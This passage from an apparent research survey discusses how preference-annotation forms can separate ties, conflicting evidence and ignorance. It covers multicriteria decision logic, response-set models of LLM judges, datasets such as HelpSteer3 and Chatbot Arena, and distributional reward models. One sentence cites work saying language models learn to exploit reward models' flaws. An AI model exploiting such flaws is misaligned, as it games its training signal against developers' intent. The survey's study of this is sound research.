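The table uses descriptive names because the original ones are easy to confuse. "Weak indifference" and "semi-indifference" swapped meanings between the 1995 paper and its sequel, *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid* (Tsoukiàs and Vincke, 1997).

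In four of the ten relations, both claims have the same value, so nothing favours either answer. Annotators with a "tie" button may well press it in all four cases, although only the first is a tie. The pair with conflicting evidence also differs from the incomparable pair, because a lawyer can look up whether an answer contains an error, but checking cannot show whether accuracy should outweigh readability. A single conflict label for comparisons would cover both cases.

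Asking how strongly an annotator prefers A does not separate the cases either. Tsoukiàs and Vincke rejected giving each preference a degree, because a low degree can come from strong evidence against the preference or from ignorance.

### Reasons for and reasons against

The table assumes that someone has already decided when there is enough evidence for or against a claim. One way to decide comes from methods for choosing between options on several criteria, which the French researcher Bernard Roy introduced in 1968. A is at least as good as B if it passes two tests:

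- **Concordance:** the criteria on which A is at least as good carry enough of the total weight.
- **Discordance:** B does not beat A by more than a set limit on any criterion that has a veto.

In *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke compare the second test to the veto in the UN Security Council. A country with a veto can block a resolution but cannot impose one. They also describe a faculty choosing between two applicants to a management course. One has better grades in almost every subject, but a very bad grade in management science, where the other is excellent. Several professors will refuse to call either applicant better or to call them equal.

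Here is the same situation with two answers, scored out of ten:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| usefulness | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| clarity | 0.3 | 9 | 7 |
| tone | 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| accuracy | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose that concordance requires a total weight of 0.7 and that any gap above 5 is a veto. A is at least as good as B on criteria with a total weight of 0.8, so it passes the first test. But B leads by 6 on accuracy, which vetoes the claim that A is at least as good as B overall. B fails the first test with a weight of 0.2, although no gap is large enough to veto it. A would have won on a weighted average, by 7.4 to 6.7, and the record would not show B's large lead on accuracy.

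Under Roy's rule, both claims fail and the answers are incomparable. Tsoukiàs and colleagues object that the claims fail for different reasons: "A is at least as good" has majority support and a veto against it, while "B is at least as good" has neither. They propose recording the two tests separately, as positive and negative reasons, which gives the four values again. The first claim gets the value "both", and the second gets "neither". There is plenty of evidence about B here, but not enough to pass either test.

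The same method works with votes. In *Modelling uncertain positive and negative reasons in decision aiding*, Öztürk and Tsoukiàs imagine a parliament of 100 members that passes a law on an ethical question only if at least 51 members vote for it and fewer than 33 vote against it.

| For | Against | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | true |
| 48 | 40 | false |
| 60 | 40 | both |
| 41 | 25 | neither |

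The last two bills both fail, but Öztürk and Tsoukiàs would advise the third bill's sponsors to negotiate with its opponents, and the fourth bill's sponsors to win over the members who did not vote. The thresholds also solve the problem of the lone dissenter, but somebody has to choose them. If an objection needed 41 votes, the third bill would pass with no sign of conflict.

Tsoukiàs and Vincke compare true-or-false logic with a four-valued logic in an example where five examiners compare five candidates, which makes ten pairs. Support requires three examiners, and two opponents count as a serious objection. True-or-false logic gives one preference, one tie and eight incomparable pairs. With four values, only two of those eight remain strictly incomparable. Two others have too little evidence, and two more are 3–2 majorities with a serious objection. The one clear preference, for candidate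 c over d, also disappears. Two examiners preferred c, one preferred d and two found them equal, so the evidence conflicts on whether d is at least as good as c. A developer who labelled answers this way would learn much more about the doubtful pairs but would have no clear preferences to train on.

Tsoukiàs and Vincke would first ask the examiners to supply missing information or resolve contradictions. If that is impossible and someone still needs a ranking, Tsoukiàs and colleagues suggest a score. An option gains a point for each claim in its favour and each objection to its rival, and loses a point for each claim in its rival's favour and each objection to itself. A clear preference gives the preferred option +2 and its rival −2. Both options get zero if they are tied or incomparable, or if the evidence is conflicting or absent. Because these four cases get the same score, the distinctions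 between them help only if someone uses them before calculating the ranking.

### The small-improvement test

A real tie is worth recording too. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives the example of three neighbours choosing between planting trees and building a playground. One prefers the trees and the other two are indifferent. If each has to name one option, and the two indifferent neighbours happen to name the playground, it wins 2–1 although nobody prefers it.

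Gerasimou let 138 people tick as many gift-card bundles as they liked on each list. When a list had two bundles, they ticked both 16% of the time. Gerasimou counted this as indifference, so a person who could not compare the bundles and ticked both would look the same as one who found them equally good.

Philosophers can test whether two options are really tied by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the two careers were not equal.

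The same steps work for a pair of answers with the label "tie":

1. Make a small improvement to A, such as correcting a clumsy sentence, and call the result A+.
2. Check that annotators prefer A+ to A.
3. Ask them to compare A+ with B. If A and B were equal, A+ should win.

A+ is answer A with one sentence corrected. When A and B give the same advice in different words, the correction should make people prefer A+ to B. When A is accurate and B is readable, one better sentence in A will probably change nobody's mind. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the second case. If A and B have the same score and the correction adds 0.5 to A's score, the model has to predict that A+ beats B 62% of the time.

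Annotators can also fail to prefer A+ to B because the difference is too small to notice. Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *Preference Modelling*, point out that indifference does not always carry over from one pair to the next. In their example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of tea, but anyone can taste the difference once enough grains are added. Suppose annotators notice only quality differences above 1, and the true qualities are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.2 for A+. They will prefer A+ to A but see no difference between A+ and B, so the test will wrongly suggest incomparability. Making A+ better than A by more than twice the smallest noticeable difference avoids this.

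The test also does not distinguish conflict from ignorance, because an annotator who knows no tenancy law will not be able to say that A+ beats B either. A failed test shows that "tie" was the wrong label, but the annotator still has to explain whether the reason was conflict or ignorance.

Philosophers disagree about what a failed test means. Some think one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others think "better" is too vague to settle the case, and still others think the options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Two options can be "on a par", which means they are comparable although none of the other three relations holds. Annotators don't have to settle this dispute, because none of the four views justifies a confident "equally good".

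Chang also assumes that every comparison is made in some respect. Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to compare for creativity, but Mozart clearly wrote more operas. An annotation form can therefore ask separately which answer is more accurate and which is clearer. Both questions may have definite answers even when the overall comparison has none.

### Two scales instead of one

Psychologists had the same problem when measuring attitudes. On a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", a person with no feelings about something and a person with strong positive and negative feelings about it may both choose the midpoint. Priester and Petty (1996) use Hamlet's attitude to suicide as an example, since a "neutral" answer would hide his conflict. They cite decades of research that treats positive and negative evaluations as separate components, including Kaplan (1972) and Thompson, Zanna and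 Griffin (1995).

The usual solution is to ask two questions. In the wording that Schneider and Schwarz (2017) give in *Mixed feelings*, respondents first think only about the positive aspects of something and rate how positive their evaluation of those is. They then do the same for the negative aspects. With P for the positive rating and N for the negative one, Schneider and Schwarz calculate

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

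The first part measures how strong the two reactions are, and the second subtracts the difference between them. *Ambivalence versus Valence* gives Kaplan's earlier formula as (P + N) − |P − N|, which is just twice the weaker rating. Suppose four annotators rate an answer on two scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"):

| Annotator | P | N | Ambivalence | Kaplan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
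| strong reasons both ways | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| no reaction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| good, with a reservation | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| clearly good | 7 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The first two annotators would both choose the midpoint of a single scale, but both formulas give them different scores. Kaplan's formula, however, gives the same score to the annotator with no reaction and the one who finds the answer clearly good. The newer formula rates the annotator with no reaction as more ambivalent than the one with a reservation, even though only the latter sees both good and bad in the answer. Both formulas were designed to measure ambivalence and do not measure a lack of evidence well, so a developer who wants to measure both should keep the two ratings.

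Ratings like these are also only moderately related to the feeling of being torn, which psychologists ask about directly. An annotator can list strong reasons on both sides and still find the choice easy.

### Are ten relations too many?

Ten relations with names like "semi-weak preference" would be impractical for annotators. Tsoukiàs and Vincke concede that their structure may look complicated for practical use, and in 1995 they suggested merging the ten relations into four: preference, weak preference, indifference and incomparability. This merger is a poor choice for feedback labels because it groups equally good answers with pairs on which the evidence conflicts in both directions, so a "tie" would again hide conflict. It also groups incomparable answers with pairs that nobody knows anything about. Tsoukiàs and Vincke call the merger tentative, and it removes the distinction between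 conflict and ignorance that they stress elsewhere.

Annotators do not need to know the ten relations. They could answer four yes-or-no questions about the reasons for and against each of the two claims, and a program could work out the relation. But they would have to answer four questions instead of one, and fine distinctions would depend on small differences in the answers. Under the five examiners' rule, for example, a 2–2 split counts as conflicting evidence if the fifth examiner finds the candidates equal, and as incomparability if the fifth cannot compare them.

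There is better evidence that people can use one extra distinction. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare lotteries and let them say either that they were indifferent or that they did not know how to rank the two. Participants used these options differently. "Don't know" answers were the slowest, and they tended to come when the lotteries were very unlike each other. In the main sample, 39% of people gave this answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of comparisons. When the lotteries were more complex and ambiguous, 76% gave it at least once. Comparing two pages of legal advice is probably harder still, but we can't infer a rate for that from lotteries.

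Nielsen and Rigotti also examined why people could not rank some lotteries. A person may be unsure how likely a verb is, which is a lack of information, or unsure how much risk they want to take, which is closer to a conflict between criteria. In a follow-up question, they asked people whether they were certain of their estimate of the chance of a verb. Of those who were uncertain, 43% had said at least once that they could not rank two lotteries, compared with 36% of those who were certain, so missing information explained little of the difficulty. An annotation form could similarly offer buttons for A, B, "equally good" and "can't rank", followed by a question, only for people who choose "can't rank", about whether they lack information or see strong reasons on both sides.

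## What people answer when forced to choose, and when given more options

A forced-choice form records which option a rater chose, but not why. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models how raters get from what they think to the option they choose. Developers can use this model to work out what they can still learn from the votes.

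### From a response set to a vote

The model starts with the response set, which contains every option a rater considers reasonable for an item. If a form asks whether answer A or answer B to the tenant's question is better, a rater's response set may be {A}, {B} or {A, B}. Response sets then become votes in three steps.

1. **Considered view.** Each response set has a share of the raters, and θ is the list of these shares. Suppose that after careful thought 40% would hold {A}, 30% {B} and 30% {A, B}.
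2. **Error.** Some raters overlook a reasonable option or endorse an unreasonable one. The matrix E moves them to the wrong response set. If one in ten of the {A, B} raters misses the merits of B, the shares become 43%, 30% and 27%.
3. **Choice.** The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set presses each button. Raters with {A} press A. If raters with {A, B} toss a coin, A gets 43 + 13.5 = 56.5% of the votes and B gets 43.5%.

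In one line, with O for the distribution of votes:

O = F(Eθ)

The model assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item is equally likely to choose A. Guerdan and colleagues concede that this may not hold in practice. A cautious rater and an easy-going one may each find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable but choose different labels.

A developer sees O and wants to know θ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, O determines θ only when the form has a separate option for every response set a rater may hold. They call such a form fully specified. Two buttons are too few to determine how many raters hold each of three response sets. A 55–45 vote fits a pool in which nobody finds both answers reasonable, with 55% holding {A} and 45% holding {B}. It also fits a pool in which 90% find both reasonable and toss a coin, while the other 10% hold {A}. Asking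 more raters gives a more precise vote share but does not narrow the range of pools that fit it.

One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to press it whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. The instruction is as important as the option, because the problem returns if raters use "maybe" for different things. Telling raters to press "unsafe" when in doubt makes their votes more uniform, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it mixes the doubtful items with the plainly unsafe ones.

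### Three pools with the same votes

Suppose three pools of a hundred raters compare the two answers to the tenant. In the first pool, everyone finds both answers reasonable. In the second, half firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. In the third, nobody knows any tenancy law. Raters who don't favour either answer choose by tossing a coin.

| Pool | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | { } | Votes for A–B |
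|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all find both reasonable | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50–50 |
| firm split | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| nobody knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50–50 |

The votes are the same on average, although a developer might want to respond differently in each case: accept either answer, find out why people disagree, or ask a lawyer. Guesses are more misleading when they aren't random. If A sounds more confident and 70% of the raters who don't know the answer choose it for that reason, their votes look exactly like those of a pool with a firm 70–30 majority.

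The empty response set in the last row is an addition to Guerdan and colleagues' model. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", their model allows {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}, but not { }. They instruct AI judges to select all options that could reasonably apply. Their software has a null option, but uses it only when a judge returns invalid text, and counts it against the judge.

A rater who knows nothing has to tick something on a response-set form. They may tick both options because either might be right, which looks the same as finding both reasonable, or tick one at random, which looks like a firm opinion. The form can distinguish a pool of raters who are firmly split from one that finds both answers reasonable, which is close to a conflict label, but it has no no-evidence label.

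Letting raters leave both boxes empty would help only partly, since a blank could mean "I can't tell", "neither option fits" or "I skipped this one". A separate "can't tell" button avoids that ambiguity.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "tie" option when raters compare two answers. If the guidelines tell raters to press "tie" whenever both answers seem a reasonable choice, the form can meet their definition of fully specified, but the label then covers conflicts as well as real ties.

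### Choosing an AI judge by its votes

Developers who want an AI judge to replace human raters often compare several models and choose the one whose verdicts agree best with people's. That works badly if people and models have the same response sets but pick from them differently. An appendix to the paper contains an example with two judges, W and Z:

| | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Picks from {A, B} | Votes for A–B | Would tick A | Would tick B |
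|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 40% | 50% | 10% | B | 40–60 | 50% | 60% |
| judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | A | 50–50 | 50% | 60% |
| judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | A | 40–60 | 40% | 100% |

Judge W sees the items exactly as people do. Judge Z never finds A alone reasonable, and finds both options reasonable four times as often as people do. Yet a comparison of votes gives Z a perfect score and ranks W below it. (The appendix gives 60% instead of 100% in the last cell, an arithmetical slip that understates how far Z is from people.)

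Guerdan and colleagues then looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments and the fluency and factual consistency of summaries. They sampled each AI judge ten times per item to estimate both its forced choices and its response sets. On fluency, the estimated chance that a judge forced to choose one option would pick the negative one, but would also have selected the positive one if allowed both, ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

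The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed that a fixed share of the raters who had chosen "not toxic", for example, would also have found "toxic" reasonable, and they varied that share over the range they had estimated for the AI judges. They used each of several agreement measures to select a judge, then tested that judge on deciding which outputs to filter out and on estimating how many have a certain property.

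In the published version, with nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected by agreement on response sets. An earlier version with eight models reported 30%. That figure came from the toxicity task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. Mistral Small ranked second to last, although its filtering decisions were the most consistent with people's simulated response sets.

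These are worst cases, and on one of the sentence-inference tasks the usual measure picked the best judge. The comparison also favours response sets to some extent, because Guerdan and colleagues used them both to select the judges and to define good performance. Their results show that votes and response sets can rank judges very differently. How often this happens with real people depends on their response sets, which the researchers did not collect.

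In a second set of experiments, with 50 artificial judges, forced choice did little harm when people and judges tended to resolve doubtful items in the same direction. Selecting judges by any of the agreement measures then gave similar quality. But a developer cannot tell from forced choices alone whether people and judges share this tendency. Using 100 ratings with both a forced choice and a response set, Guerdan and colleagues could estimate how one relates to the other, correct the remaining data, and select judges almost as good as with complete response sets. This sample was simulated too, but a developer could collect a real one cheaply.

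Forced choice also leaves a policy decision to individual raters. Suppose a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A children's website may want to remove it, while a researcher measuring how often a chatbot insults people may not want to count it. Response sets let each apply their own rule to the same data. With forced choices, the raters have already applied rules, which probably differ from one rater to another.

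### What current forms offer, and what happens to the answers

Several current forms offer more than A and B, but the additional answers rarely survive the processing that follows.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each pair, on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The scale has no zero, so nobody could call the answers equal. The only other option was "Neither response is valid", which is a judgement about quality and not an admission that one cannot judge. NVIDIA then processed the scores as follows:

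- If even one annotator had chosen "Neither response is valid", it removed the pair.
- It kept the three scores that were closest to each other.
- If these three still differed by more than two points, it removed the pair.
- It averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Some pairs end up with a score of 0, which the dataset labels "A = B". Under these rules, that happens only when two annotators slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for instance, average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The "A = B" label therefore always marks a mild disagreement. Wang and colleagues publish these pairs but leave them out when they train reward models.

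A much sharper disagreement can disappear altogether. If three of five annotators call B much better and the other two call A much better, the filtering keeps the three matching scores and the pair gets a 3, the strongest possible preference. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they say is partly due to the filtering.

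The share of zeros also differs between groups of annotators. Scores for the multilingual pairs peak near 0, while scores for the other pairs peak near −2 and 2. Different companies supplied the annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one company trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the difference may instead be because the multilingual prompts were easier.

Reward models trained on the data still scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best. Both tests measure how well a model picks the better answer. The new data also covered more subjects and came from more specialised annotators, so we can't infer that discarding pairs helped, but a developer can evidently train a strong reward model without the discarded pairs. Meta likewise discarded pairs of similar answers when it trained Llama 3.

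Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has had four buttons since April 2023: A is better, B is better, tie, and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad".

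Chen and colleagues explain this button with a simple model in which a voter perceives the quality of each answer and presses "both are bad" if neither reaches the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer. If the threshold is 5, a voter who rates the answers 4 and 1 presses the same button as a voter who rates them both 1, so the form does not record the first voter's clear preference. Like the option in NVIDIA's form, the button is for people who have reached a verdict, and Arena has no button for people who can't reach one.

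The meaning of "both are bad" also changed over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, its share of votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among returning voters, whom Chen and colleagues could identify only by network address, so harsher new voters do not explain the change. The prompts do not explain it either, as far as the data describe them. People seem to have raised their standards as better models appeared, so pooling "both are bad" labels from different years mixes different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest recording the date of each vote and having people keep judging some fixed reference pairs. When they used votes on pairs of other models to correct for the drift, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

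*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes a similar site for AI agents that operate a computer. Judges can choose either agent, declare a tie, mark both results unacceptable or abstain. The site stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in the ratings, giving each agent half a win, because it "carries no preference between the two".

Counting the vote as half a win for each agent can still change their ratings, though. In the paper's illustrative example, the strongest agent has a rating of 1140 and the weakest 877, so the stronger one's expected score is 0.82 per comparison. If both fail at a task that is too hard for either, the stronger agent gets 0.5, and the instant update after the vote would lower its rating by about seven points and raise the weaker agent's by about the same amount. To treat the vote as no evidence about which agent is better, the site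 would have to leave it out of the rating.

When several people judge the same comparison, their disagreement can also become a tie. An agent wins only if it gets more votes than its rival and more than the ties and "both unacceptable" votes combined. One vote for each agent and one vote for a tie therefore count as a tie.

When someone abstains on CoArena, the site records the reason, returns the comparison to the queue for someone else and leaves the abstention out of the rating. It also publishes the rate for each reason, because frequent abstentions on one kind of task are informative about those tasks. This is close to a usable no-evidence label, and it keeps information that Christiano and colleagues lost in 2017 by leaving "can't tell" answers out of their database. But Kovuru and Jannu report no measurements from a running site, so it is unclear how often people would abstain or what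 reasons they would give.

### The case against extra buttons

Arena's votes also support using plain comparisons. While the share of "both are bad" votes rose, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. People kept agreeing on which answer was better even as they became harder to satisfy. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties stayed flat, so Arena lost some comparisons by offering that option. A form could avoid that loss by asking which answer is better and then, separately, whether that answer is good enough.

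A "can't tell" button raises a different worry, that people may choose it when they could have given an answer. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. They used to offer a "no opinion" option so that people without a view would not invent one. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested this option in nine experiments within three household surveys. It appealed most to people with less education and people who put little effort into answering, and leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that the option may discourage people from working out and reporting opinions they have.

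The same could easily happen with annotators, especially if they are paid per item and "can't tell" is the quickest answer. Even hesitant choices can be useful in aggregate, and that information is lost if the form lets all of these raters opt out. Suppose raters who would have pressed "can't tell" pick the better answer 60% of the time when they have to choose, and do so independently. The majority of a hundred such choices is then right about 97% of the time.

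Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not reflect an opinion at all. They draw on Converse's (1964) study of public opinion, in which people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but expect more non-attitudes when annotators judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

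They tested this on two existing datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was also systematic, which weakens the argument that hesitant choices are valuable in bulk, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

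Removing any group of annotators changes some close votes, so the 18.6% has to be compared with the result of removing the same number at random. It is not the share of labels that were guesses. Inconsistent annotators may also have had reasons for their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator who sees strong arguments on both sides may give different answers on different days, and so may one who knows nothing about the subject, so inconsistency alone is not enough to tell whether the conflict label or the no-evidence label would fit. Ghafouri and colleagues' proposal to exclude or downweight non-attitudes would also delete the record that somebody could not judge the item.

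The two findings are compatible, because some people who say "no opinion" do have one, while others give an opinion they don't hold. For feedback labels, the decision depends on how common each group is among annotators, which household surveys cannot establish. Nielsen and Rigotti's lottery experiments offer a small hint, because "don't know" was the slowest answer, and people avoiding work would probably answer quickly.

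### An experiment that could decide it

A developer could answer the question directly by giving annotators different forms for the same pairs:

1. Assign annotators at random to a forced-choice form or to the same form with a "can't tell" button.
2. When someone presses "can't tell", record it, then ask which answer they would choose if they had to.
3. Compare these reluctant choices with verdicts from experts who have checked the facts.
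4. Show the annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order of the answers reversed.

If the reluctant choices match the experts about 50% of the time, the button removes noise. If they match 65% of the time, a form that offers the button with no follow-up question loses useful information. If they match only 35% of the time, something is misleading the annotators, perhaps a confident tone, and forcing a choice damages the labels. Questions of taste have no expert verdict for comparison, so most of the evidence has to come from the repeated pairs.

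The developer could plant some pairs to check how people use the button. If one answer is obviously wrong, an annotator who presses "can't tell" is probably saving effort. If both answers cite the law of a country that does not exist, an annotator who confidently picks a winner is guessing. The developer could also train one reward model on each version of the data and compare them on held-out pairs. A useful button should improve the reward model, or at least help it identify pairs that people cannot judge.

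The second step of this experiment could also be used in ordinary annotation. It records that the annotator couldn't tell and still collects a choice, so developers can decide later whether to train on it. The follow-up question adds little time overall because only people who press "can't tell" see it. Lazy annotators no longer save effort by pressing the button, but honest ones may learn that admitting ignorance means more work. NVIDIA's form deals with this by asking for a short written justification whichever option the annotator chooses, which makes every label slower and more expensive to collect.

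## What disagreement between annotators consists of

When four annotators compare two answers and split 3–1, a developer can treat the odd vote as a mistake or as information. Standard training methods treat it as a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) supports this treatment, arguing that preference datasets contain wrong labels, that reward models memorise them, and that language models then learn to exploit the reward models' flaws. But it also points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A developer can therefore learn something about the prompt from a split, even if an annotator did make a mistake.

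Finding out why annotators disagree requires their individual votes, which developers seldom publish. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released and analysed the votes for two datasets that consist mainly of real requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers and could call one answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between the two answers as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

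A pair of answers is "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not see how often annotators disagreed.

### Ten causes of a split

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

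| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unclear task | which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| format | when to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| aesthetic taste | which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| complexity | how much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| safety | refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
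| capabilities | refusals because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| comply or refuse | whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| two refusals | which refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| errors | false statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that style, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. When three of them labelled the causes of 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (0.68 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the percentages for individual causes are rough.

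The "errors" row counts faults in the answers. Annotators who missed a fault made a mistake, but others may have noticed it and considered it minor. Annotators' mistakes can also be counted in the other rows. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a researcher reading the pair would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The 14% and 24% are therefore not an upper limit on annotators' mistakes, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

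### Why a contested pair looks like a clear preference

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority labels and another on all the individual annotators' labels. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, on pairs that were not in its training data.

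| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on every label made the models less confident about all three kinds of pair, but it hardly helped them distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the model trained on all labels was slightly more confident (0.69) than on agreed preferences.

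A reward model is more likely to score a contested pair like a clear preference than like a tie, even though the loss for an evenly split pair is lowest at a margin of zero. The model has to score new pairs from their text alone, and contested answers often differ visibly, for example in length, while tied answers tend to resemble each other. A model that has learned to favour longer answers will score two answers of very different lengths far apart, even if annotators would be split between them.

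Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in *Beyond the Binary*. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. Whether the answers were paraphrases of each other made almost no difference (0.63 against 0.64). The estimates are three people's forecasts, not votes, but they also suggest that reward models have more trouble with several good answers than with near-identical ones.

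### A score with a spread

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In their main version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then has

mean = μ_A − μ_B
variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to give similar answers similar scores. During training, ρ depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' votes.

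Suppose two answers have the same mean, and ρ is zero. The prediction then depends on the spread:

| σ of each answer | Tie | Slight preference for A or B | Significant preference for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 33% | 48% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of zero. The distributional model predicts that most people will find the first pair equal and that people will disagree about the second.

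Zhang and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model detects contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49. The distributional model got 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's preferences as accurately as the single-score models did.

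A second version for HelpSteer2 predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5 and flags answers that seem likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC was 0.65, 0.16 above the best single-score model, although its accuracy on preferences fell from 0.68 to 0.66. An AUROC of 0.65 means it ranks a contested pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for replacing their votes.

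*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that votes for A or B alone are not enough to learn the spread. Means of 2 for A and 1 for B, with standard deviations of 1, predict that 76% of people will prefer A. Doubling the means and standard deviations gives the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using ties and strengths of preference, since the doubled values would predict fewer ties.

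*Variance-aware Reward Modeling* instead adds two questions about each answer, whether its quality reaches a low bar and whether it reaches a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. A model trained on MultiPref with these extra labels scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73% for the same kind of model without them. The extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may simply be due to learning from stronger models.

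A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot distinguish two opposed groups from a broad range of opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can predict several peaks and did so more often for HelpSteer2 examples on which annotators disagreed more strongly. But even an accurate distribution does not show why annotators disagreed, because guesses can spread as widely as firm, opposed views. A distributional reward model can therefore help separate a conflict from a tie, but it does not provide a no-evidence label.

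### How AI judges treat refusals and clarifying questions

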